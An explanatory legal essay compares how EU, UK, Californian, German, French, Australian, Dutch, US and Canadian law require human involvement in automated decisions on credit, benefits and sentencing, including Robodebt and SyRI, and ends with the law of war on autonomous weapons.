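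The ruling also places duties on the agency, which cannot grant the loan. An agency employee can correct a mistaken entry and recalculate the score, but only the bank can decide that the decorator deserves the money anyway. The agency may also struggle to find an exception that fits, since it usually has no contract with the people it scores. It might argue that the bank's contract is enough, because the article refers to a contract with "a data controller", meaning any organisation that decides how to use the data. That reading is possible, but it would undo much of the effect of SCHUFA.

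The same reasoning could apply beyond credit. If a contractor's software scored disability claims and caseworkers almost always followed the score, a court might well find that the contractor had made the decision before any caseworker opened the file.

### What the refused person can find out

A right to contest a refusal is of little use to someone who cannot tell what went wrong. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, but *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, noted that SCHUFA left the extent of this right undecided. The CJEU addressed it in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*.

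An Austrian mobile phone company refused CK a contract that would have cost ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK's credit as insufficient in an automated assessment. CK asked the agency to explain, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered it to do so. The agency challenged the order and lost, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, saying that the agency had already explained enough.

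The CJEU held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet this requirement, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the outcome. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

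For the decorator, an adequate answer might be that two late phone bills lowered his score by 40 points and that he would have passed without them. He could check this, and if one of the bills belonged to a previous tenant, he would know what to dispute.

An explanation of this kind can be true and still mislead. In a model with hundreds of inputs, many different changes might have turned the refusal into an approval, and the company chooses which of them to mention. It could name the late bills and leave out that a different postcode would also have been enough, which might be evidence of discrimination.

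The Court did limit how much a company can hide. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides whether it is a trade secret and weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. The applicant might still never see the information. Member states may not decide the outcome in advance with a rule that trade secrets normally prevail, as Austrian law had done.

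### Oversight of the whole system

The AI Act starts from the system, not from the person it affects. Its strictest duties apply to AI that the Act classes as high-risk, which includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 mainly addresses the company that develops the system. It must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and those people must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

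- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

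Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as the bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The bank could therefore break the law by assigning oversight to an untrained intern, even if the developer had met its own obligations by providing an excellent control panel.

These duties are broader than Article 22 in one respect, because they are not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. They also apply when a system only recommends a refusal to a clerk, which is where automation bias is most likely to matter. Whether people can resist that bias once they know about it is a separate, empirical question.

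But the Act gives the decorator much less control over what happens to him. The bank could appoint six well-trained analysts who watch the approval rates for 50,000 applications and intervene when the figures look odd. They could reverse his refusal, but they would have no general duty to read his application, and he could not use Article 14 to make them. The Act requires the bank to tell him that it is using a high-risk system. It also lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions, but it does not let them demand that a person decide again.

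The two laws also cover different technology. Article 22 applies to any automated processing, so it would cover the disability agency's points table even if the table is too simple to count as AI.

The Act comes closest to requiring human judgement in each case when a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Suppose cameras at a stadium match a visitor to a list of banned fans. Before the guards turn him away on that basis, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the match. A power to override the match afterwards would not be enough. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a mistaken match in those settings can deprive someone of their liberty.

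### What has changed by December 2026

The bank does not yet have to follow Articles 14 and 26. They were due to apply to credit scoring and similar uses from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, the delay is 16 months for these uses, until 2 December 2027, and 12 months for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and law enforcement alongside credit assessment among the uses affected. The postponement reduces the human role the law requires for over a year, and for longer with older software. Under the Act's transitional rules, systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly,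 though systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply.

A more direct attempt to change Article 22 has so far not succeeded. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, including the GDPR. The proposal replaced the article's opening words about a right with a provision that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" where one of the three exceptions applied. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, described this as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

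The proposal's change to the contract exception would have made more practical difference. Automation would have counted as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise", so the bank could have refused the decorator by software alone even if its clerks were available to decide. He could still have asked for a person to intervene afterwards, because the proposal did not change those safeguards.

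Member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were unenthusiastic. Their first draft dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), appears to restore the "right not to be subject" wording, although its preamble still allows a firm to automate a decision that a person could make. The Council presidency's June list of its GDPR simplifications, in *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), does not mention Article 22.

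The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that final negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had settled its own position. A draft from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In mid-November, the page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR amendments as planned. Article 22 therefore applies in its original wording, as interpreted in SCHUFA, and the Commission's version seems unlikely to pass intact.

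The United Kingdom has gone further than the Commission proposed. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. They let an organisation use software alone to make a significant decision on almost any lawful ground for using the data. A British bank, for example, no longer needs explicit consent, a statute or a contract that requires automation. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so an agency would still need a specific justification to let software alone refuse a disability benefit.

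The British law still requires organisations to tell people about a solely automated decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It also defines "solely" more explicitly than the GDPR does, as the absence of "meaningful human involvement", and requires anyone applying this test to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a future government could make the test stricter or looser without a new act of Parliament. The change narrows the human role because most solely automated decisions, which were previously prohibited with exceptions, are now permitted with a right of appeal.

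California is moving in the opposite direction from a much lower starting point. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the relevant part. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A business must notify people before using the technology on them, explain on request how the technology reached a result, and generally let them opt out. It need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision.

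The rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This definition of real human involvement is clearer than anything in the GDPR. But the agency's earlier drafts would also have covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, for instance by supplying a score used as a key factor. That would have brought California close to the SCHUFA ruling. The final rules give people a larger role in decisions than they would have without rules, but a smaller one than the agency first intended.

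### One refused loan under each law

The decorator's prospects now depend on where he lives. The table assumes that software alone refused him.

| Law | Who must look | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Someone at the bank, and someone at the credit agency if its score settled the matter | Before the refusal, unless an exception applies; otherwise after he asks | The bank's employee can grant the loan; the agency's can only correct the score |
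| EU, AI Act Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 | Trained staff who oversee the software, though not necessarily his application | While the software is running | Override a result or stop the software |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Someone at the bank | After he asks | Reconsider the refusal and change it |
| California, from January 2027, if the rules cover the lender's data | A reviewer, or whoever decides in place of the software | After he appeals, or from the start if he opts out | Overturn the refusal, or make the decision |

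EU and British law differ less in practice than in their wording. If a bank in the EU can rely on the contract exception, it can make the first decision automatically, and the applicant has to ask for a human one, as he would in Britain. The EU applicant's advantage is that the bank must be able to justify using the exception. In either place, an applicant who never asks gets no human judgement, so the requirement that a person judge certain matters often becomes only a right to have a person review the automated decision.

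A separate EU law, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, gives him a better claim. It covers most personal loans up to €100,000 and required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the applicant can obtain an explanation from the lender, give his point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. He doesn't have to show that the decision was solely automated. He also deals with the lender, which can change the result, whereas under SCHUFA he may have to go to an agency that cannot.

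In California, the new rules may not help him. The privacy agency's list of significant decisions includes lending, but the state's privacy act excludes personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law that covers most of the data banks and other lenders collect from people who apply for personal loans. Much ordinary lending is therefore outside the rules. Federal credit law would still require the lender to give him the main reasons for the refusal and would let him dispute errors in his credit file, but it would not require anyone at the bank to reconsider.

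The bank might respond by having a clerk confirm each refusal before the letter goes out. She sees the score and a recommendation to refuse, and she confirms 300 refusals a day. In the EU, the bank would argue that the decision is no longer solely automated. But if she almost always follows the agency's score, under SCHUFA the score itself counts as the decision, and the agency has to find an exception. A British court would ask how meaningful her involvement was and how much of the result came from profiling. Under Californian rules, where they apply, the outcome would depend on whether she analysed anything besides the score and could have approved the application. The AI Act will eventually require the bank to train her and give her the authority to disagree. None of these laws sets a minimum time for reading an application, so the bank could allow her ninety seconds for each one and still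 argue that a person had decided.

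## When a public body may let a machine exercise a legal power

A public agency can refuse a benefit or demand a repayment only if a statute gives it the power to do so, whereas a bank may refuse almost any loan unless a law stops it. The statute usually gives the agency's power to a particular person, such as a minister or the head of a department. That person cannot read every claim, so the statute also lets them delegate to officials of certain ranks. A computer holds no rank, so if software refuses a disability claim and nobody with delegated power has considered the claim, a court may conclude that the agency has not yet made a decision.

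That conclusion could help the claimant because her claim would still be open. But tribunals generally review decisions, so she might have nothing to appeal against. She might also be unable to rely on an approval if the agency later denied having decided to pay her.

A public body can treat the software as a tool, like a calculator, so that the official who uses it makes the decision. This works only if an official actually decides. Otherwise, parliament can give the computer's output the force of an official's decision. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if one of the minister's officers is responsible for its operation. Australian social security law treats an authorised program's output as the department head's decision. These rules keep an official answerable, but they do not ensure that the program applies the law correctly.

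### Conditions on the power and conditions on the software

Germany's general rule is section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, available in LexMea's online edition, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. An authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is discretion over what to do once the facts are clear, as when an agency "may" waive a fee. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is latitude in judging whether the facts meet a standard, as when examiners grade an essay and the courts defer to them.

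Broadcasting fees fit these conditions well because nearly every household owes the same monthly sum. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, in Bavaria's online statute book, Gesetze Bayern, therefore lets the regional broadcaster automate its fee notices, but again excludes decisions that involve discretion.

Section 35a makes the argument from discretion a legal rule, but it excludes fewer decisions from automation than it seems to. A vague phrase such as "substantial help at night" does not in itself give German officials any latitude, because the courts normally decide for themselves whether the facts satisfy it. An agency could therefore argue that it has no discretion in applying the phrase, even though applying it takes judgement. The disability claimant would not get even this limited protection, because her claim would fall under Germany's social code, which permits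 full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

Both German laws require an authority that automates decisions to consider any relevant facts the person reports that the automatic procedure would miss. The version of the rules from the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, includes the same duty. If the claimant writes that she can walk fifty metres but often falls, the agency cannot ignore this just because its form has no box for falls.

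France's conditions concern the software more than the power. In 2018 its parliament widened the scope for fully automated administrative decisions, and a group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which can review statutes before they take effect. They feared that officials using self-learning algorithms would give up their power to set the rules, and that nobody could know those rules in advance. The Conseil constitutionnel, in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), upheld the law because it surrounded automation with safeguards:

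- The software may apply only rules and criteria that the authority has fixed beforehand.
- The authority must say that it used an algorithm, explain its main features on request and allow an appeal.
- It may not rely on the algorithm alone if the processing involves sensitive data, or if legally protected secrets prevent it from disclosing those features.
- It must understand the system well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled the person's case.

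The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. That would rule out a model that retrains itself every night on the previous day's files. A model that engineers train once, test and then freeze might be allowed, but if it has millions of parameters, the authority would probably struggle to explain an individual result.

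French law could thus allow software to make a discretionary decision by fixed criteria, which section 35a would forbid. Section 35a does not mention software that learns. French law also imposes some requirements when an algorithm only assists. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) discusses a case about university admissions in which the Council held that each university must publish its criteria afterwards and disclose how far it used algorithms to apply them.

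### The tax letter that was not a decision

Australia has no general rule of this kind, so its courts had to work out whether a decision requires somebody to think. The leading case is the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and he asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer typed a few details into a template, and the system generated a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later agreed to cancel only a small part of the interest.

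All three appeal judges thought the letter, on its natural reading, settled the whole debt, but two of them still ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision to cancel interest needs a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision for the letter to express. They accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such cases would not arise very often. Pintarich then failed to get a hearing in the High Court, as Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* records.

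Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He doubted that such cases would stay rare, because departments already used computers to make decisions in bulk and involved people only on review. He would have asked whether the agency was following its normal practices and whether people outside it would take the result for a decision. Under the majority's test, he warned, an agency could disown a letter by pointing to a difference between its wording and what the official had been thinking. A taxpayer who receives such a letter cannot know about that difference, and neither could the bank that had lent money in reliance on this one.

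The majority's test resembles the demand that a person must judge certain matters, but here it worked against the citizen. The tax office argued that its own officer had not thought about Pintarich's case, so that it would not be bound by the letter it had sent him. If the disability agency's software told a claimant that she had won, and no statute gave the software's output legal force, the agency could try the same argument. It might not succeed, because the majority conceded that its test may not suit every issue, and the software in Pintarich's case had only filled in a letter. Kerr's approach holds the agency to what it sends out, which gives it a reason to have someone read the letters first.

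### Robodebt

A statute that gives legal force to a computer's output deals with the problem in *Pintarich*. Australia's benefits agency had such a statute but still unlawfully claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), it averaged a person's income from tax records over a period and compared the fortnightly figure with what the person had reported. The agency asked people to explain any difference, and claimed a debt from those who did not do so to its satisfaction.

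A simplified example shows how this created debts that people did not owe. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. A woman works for the first half of the year, earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full A$500 each time.

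Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. The software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 when she earned nothing. An income of A$1,000 would reduce her benefit by half of A$900, or A$450. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights and a total debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate only for people whose income hardly changes. Peter Whiteford, who reported on the method to the later public inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that many benefit recipients do not work standard full-time hours (*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*). Averaging is especially likely to misstate students' income, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

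The method was unlawful because the statute based each payment on income in the fortnight concerned. An annual total can be a reason to ask questions, but it cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The agency nevertheless treated the average as proof unless the recipient could show otherwise. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme noted that the agency pursued supposed overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. A clerk using the same method by hand would also have broken the law, but much more slowly. The scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016, according to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers.

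The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging when recipients appealed, but the Federal Court of Australia found that the government continued the scheme anyway. Each successful appeal corrected only one debt, and other recipients could not easily learn of the rulings because the tribunal did not routinely publish its first-instance decisions on benefits. The government stopped defending averaged debts only in November 2019, when a recipient's test case reached the Federal Court.

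In 2022 the government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents and evidence, which traced the illegality to people's actions. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the statute. Ministers learned from a briefing in February 2015 that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said it needed none, and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the findings against him. Holmes also concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, nearly three years before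 it stopped.

The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automation in government, a body to audit automated decisions, and the publication of algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. A sealed chapter recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution.

In 2021 the government settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunding debts, and agreed to court declarations that some of its decisions were invalid, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Documents that the inquiry uncovered then supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. The government settled again, so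 no court decided whether its officials had committed misfeasance. Justice Jonathan Beach approved the second settlement in June 2026, worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the number of registered claimants at about 125,000 and the government's total costs at more than A$2.4 billion.

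Most people who repaid a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or apply for an individual assessment of their losses. If the woman in the example had received her notice in 2016 and wanted an individual assessment, she would still be waiting for payment. Services Australia expects to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

### Secret risk scores in The Hague and Wisconsin

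Unlike Robodebt, which violated the statute it was meant to enforce, the Dutch government's SyRI system was authorised by statute, but a court ruled against the statute itself. SyRI combined official records, such as those on work, tax, benefits, housing and debts, to identify people who might be committing fraud, and authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. A flag could lead to an investigation but did not itself stop anyone's benefits.

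Civil liberties groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state would not disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, and it had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so neither these people nor the court could check whether the system discriminated against poor or immigrant residents. The court left open whether a flag met the GDPR's definition of a solely automated decision, because the convention protects privacy whether or not a person makes the final decision.

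In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court was more tolerant of secrecy because a judge had passed the sentence. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in 2013 to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret, and that a score based on other offenders denied him an individual sentence.

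The court upheld the sentence in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers and the public records used in the scores, and that the judge had independent reasons for the sentence. For later cases, it barred judges from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also required reports to warn judges that the method is secret and that the scores rest on data about groups.

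These limits are difficult to enforce. A judge who has seen a "high risk" score can pass a long sentence, cite the seriousness of the offence and believe that the score made no difference. Checking the inputs also gives a defendant only limited help, since Loomis could correct a wrong date of birth but could not find out how heavily the program weighed his age. The Dutch court treated this kind of secrecy as a defect that could invalidate the whole system, whereas the Wisconsin court considered that a judge's involvement largely made up for it.

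### From correcting decisions to checking systems

The courts reached all four uses of software, but slowly.

| Case | Software in use | Outcome in court | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pintarich | Letter generated in December 2014 | Appeal lost in May 2018 | Over three years |
| Robodebt | From July 2015 | Government conceded in November 2019 | Over four years |
| SyRI | Statute in force from 2014 | Statute held unlawful in February 2020 | About six years |
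| Loomis | Score used in 2013 | Sentence upheld, with limits, in July 2016 | About three years |

Delay in correcting an error matters more when a system repeats it thousands of times a week than when it leads to a single mistaken refusal. A remedy that depends on individuals coming forward also works badly when they do not know a system has assessed them, as with SyRI.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has bound most federal departments since 2019, requires them to complete and publish an impact assessment before they use software to make or support administrative decisions. The assessment assigns the system one of four levels, according to how serious and lasting its effects could be. The software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Departments must also give notice and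 explain results, and these requirements are stricter at higher levels. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments until June 2026 to make older systems comply.

An assessment of this kind would have prompted officials to ask whether the rule in the Robodebt software matched the statute. But Australian officials had already asked that and received an unwelcome answer, so an assessment might not have stopped them. The Canadian directive is also an instruction from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the civil service, rather than a statute. A claimant therefore cannot count on a court to cancel a refusal merely because the department skipped its assessment.

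Australia has not yet adopted a comparable framework. The government accepted the Royal Commission's recommendation to consider one, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported, and began consulting on it in November 2024. An opinion article in The New Daily (April 2026) complained that nothing had changed. It also said that people who challenge some newer automated assessments can only get an order for another assessment, which the system then decides again. If so, they have less recourse than Robodebt's victims, who could ask a tribunal to set a debt aside.

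Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, is somewhat more positive about the reforms Australia has made or considered since Robodebt. He thinks they protect individual rights better and might help with systemic harm, though that is untested. He also thinks they do little about the political and institutional pressures that produce such schemes. In one modest change, from 10 December 2026 federal agencies and many companies will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make by computer, or with substantial help from one, and what personal information they use. A benefit recipient will be able to learn that software may assess her, but the policy need not include the formula.

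## What the law of war requires of the people behind an autonomous attack

The law of war addresses only people and the organisations they act for. It has no equivalent of the statutes that let a benefits agency's software make official decisions. The Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) stated in its December 2025 draft that international humanitarian law places its obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines".

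This sentence may or may not be in the final report, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, did not mention changing it when he presented a revised draft a day earlier and listed his main changes (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). But negotiations continued that night, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The legal duties are the same either way, because they come from treaties and custom, which an expert report cannot alter.

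If a weapon has no legal duties, a person must be responsible for every legal judgement that an attack requires. With an autonomous weapon, that person may have to judge before launch, because nobody may be able to intervene afterwards. But this principle leaves open whether she must make each judgement entirely herself or may delegate part of it to the machine and take responsibility for the result.

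### Six radars and four munitions

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but states widely accept its main targeting rules as customary law, which binds everyone.

Suppose a commander wants to send bombers through a gap in the enemy's air defences. At 2 a.m. she launches four radar-hunting munitions, similar to Harpy, over a 20-by-15-kilometre block of desert. Each can search for two hours and strike once, and its blast endangers anyone within 100 metres. Intelligence officers believe there are six enemy radars in the block, and a reconnaissance flight the previous evening detected no civilians.

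Four strikes would endanger about 0.13 square kilometres out of 300. But the commander does not know where they will fall, so she needs to know enough about all 300 square kilometres, for the whole two hours.

| Rule | What someone must know | Who | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review (Article 36) | How the munition behaves in its expected uses | The state that develops or buys it | Before adopting it, and again after significant changes |
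| Distinction (Articles 48 and 51) | What could trigger a strike, and whether it would be a lawful target | The commander and her planners | Before launch |
| Verification (Article 57) | Whether the object about to be hit is a military objective | Those who plan or decide upon the attack | From planning until the strike |
| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | The expected civilian harm and the military advantage | Those who plan or decide upon the attack | Disputed: before launch, or once the munition has found a target |
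| Other precautions (Article 57) | Whether another weapon, target or time would endanger fewer civilians, and whether anything has changed | Anyone with discretion over how to carry out the attack | Before launch and, where feasible, until the strike |

The legal review takes place long before any particular attack. The munition's reviewers would need to know which radar signals are in its library, how often it confuses one radar with another and how it reacts to decoys. They would have to reject a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), such weapons include any whose users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, and probably complex swarms that learn and behave in unplanned ways.

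The state must also review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects. A software update that added a new class of radar to the library would probably require a new review. A weapon that kept learning in service would be harder to deal with, because its behavior might change after the reviewers tested it. Even a sound review shows only that an army can use the munition lawfully in the conditions the reviewers considered, so the commander still has to decide whether each attack is lawful.

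The people behind an autonomous attack must first apply the principle of distinction. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An air-defence radar normally meets both conditions because of what it is, but a lorry that carries soldiers in the morning and vegetables in the afternoon may meet them for only a few hours. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships.

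The commander must also find out what else in the block could trigger a strike, such as a weather station with a similar signal. In the ICRC's view, activating the munitions without knowing this would be an indiscriminate attack, even if they happened to hit only enemy radars.

The proportionality rule sets no figure for how much civilian harm would be excessive, and she may count only a concrete and direct military advantage. She must include foreseeable indirect harm, such as a village losing its water because a strike cut the power to its pump. When she assesses the advantage, she may consider what destroying each radar would contribute to the whole bombing raid. If her superiors cancel the raid at 3 a.m., that advantage shrinks, and so does the amount of civilian harm it could justify.

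In the empty desert she expects no civilian harm, so proportionality is easy to satisfy, but she must still take precautions. If a munition with a camera and a datalink could destroy the same radars with less risk to civilians, and using it were feasible, she might have to choose it. Feasible means practicable, given both humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC adds that if another weapon would have left time for someone to intervene, an army cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying its autonomous weapon was too fast.

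### When the commander's judgement lapses

The commander may have good grounds at 2 a.m. to consider the attack lawful, but one change in the facts could make that judgement wrong before the munitions strike.

Suppose a clinic with 15 patients and staff stands 60 metres from one of the radars. The radar is still a military objective, so attacking it does not violate the rule of distinction. But the commander can no longer assume that a strike would harm no civilians, and she must judge whether destroying this one radar justifies the deaths it may cause. If she knows about the clinic before launch, she can exclude that part of the desert or use a different weapon there. The munition cannot detect the clinic, because a radar's signal is the same whether it stands beside a clinic or in empty desert.

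If aid workers set up the clinic at 2:30 a.m. and she had no reason to expect it, she may have complied with the law even if the strike kills patients. Under the ICRC's standard, she only has to consider changes that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable. If she learns of the clinic in time, she must do everything feasible to cancel the strike. Without a datalink she may be unable to cancel it, so she has good reason to consider, before choosing a weapon, whether she could recall it.

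Now suppose there is no clinic, but one radar crew surrenders to advancing ground troops and leaves the radar running. The law forbids attacks on people who have surrendered. The radar may also have stopped being a military objective, since the attackers now hold it and would gain little by destroying it. But its signal has not changed, so the munition dives. The proportionality rule does not protect the crew because, as worded, it counts only harm to civilians. Harpy's manufacturer says the munition aborts its attack if the radar stops transmitting, but a wounded crew may be unable to switch the radar off. If the commander knows that ground troops could reach the block within two hours, she must plan for a possible surrender, for instance by keeping the troops out until the search ends.

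A longer search can invalidate her judgement even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose the munitions can stay in the air for six hours, until 8 a.m., and miners arrive at a salt works in the block at 6 a.m. The reconnaissance flight gave her reason to believe that the desert would be empty overnight, but not during the working day. Her judgement would still hold if she set the munitions to deactivate before 6 a.m. The ICRC recommends limits on time, area and number of strikes because they reduce the number of situations a commander has to foresee.

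### Sari on verifying a target nobody has chosen

The ICRC considers that an autonomous attack begins when a person activates the weapon. It compares this to a landmine treaty, which applies several rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, not only when someone steps on it. Only people can make the legal assessments, and the weapon selects its targets without human involvement, so the commander has to assess every possible strike before launch.

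Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argued that she cannot finish that task so early. Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, started from Article 57. Under this rule, the people who plan or approve an attack must take every feasible step to check that "the objectives to be attacked" are lawful targets. He divided verification into four tasks:

1. Gather information about the possible target.
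2. Assess how reliable that information is.
3. Decide whether the target is a military objective in law.
4. Confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that the earlier findings concern.

In a radar hunt, people complete the third task in advance by deciding that active enemy air-defence radars are military objectives. They also compile the library of signals and decide how closely a detected signal must match it. The munition then picks up a signal, checks it against the library and selects a particular radar, so it performs the fourth task and much of the first two.

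The fourth task is essential to Sari's argument. He wrote in *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, that a person can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. In support, he cited military manuals and the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces around Sarajevo. The appeal judges held that the character of a zone did not make attacks on it lawful, and that civilians and combatants had to be distinguished case by case.

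At 2 a.m. the commander has no particular radar to confirm, so on Sari's analysis she cannot yet finish verifying the target. Sari makes the same argument about proportionality, because the expected civilian harm depends on where the actual target is. The duties continue after launch, and those who planned the attack can meet them in three ways. The weapon can send its data back to a person who makes the assessment, which takes time. It can make the assessment itself, though Sari accepts that current systems cannot make the value judgements that proportionality requires. Or engineers can program it to break off the attack whenever civilians or civilian objects might be at risk, which would make it less useful.

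Sari also thinks the ICRC contradicts itself. The ICRC accepts that machines may perform technical tasks but reserves legal determinations for people, whereas Sari argues that checking a signal against a profile involves both. The ICRC also warns against classifying objects in advance and says instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions. If so, something must keep checking after launch, and in a weapon that selects its own targets, only the machine can do this. If the law reserved every legal determination for people, no autonomous weapon could comply with it. Benvenisti and Lieblich accept this conclusion, but the ICRC does not.

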